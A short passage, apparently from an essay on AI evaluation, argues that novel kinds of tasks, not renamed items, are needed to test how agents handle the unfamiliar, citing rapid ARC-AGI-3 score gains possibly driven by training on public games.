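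New names would do little to make a test unfamiliar to an agent trained on thousands of databases with strange names. That would require a new kind of task, and even that may not stay unfamiliar for long. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard harness rose from under 1% to 81% in eight months, perhaps partly because developers could train on the public games. The first results on a new kind of test are therefore the clearest evidence of how systems handle something unfamiliar, although newer models may soon replace the ones tested.
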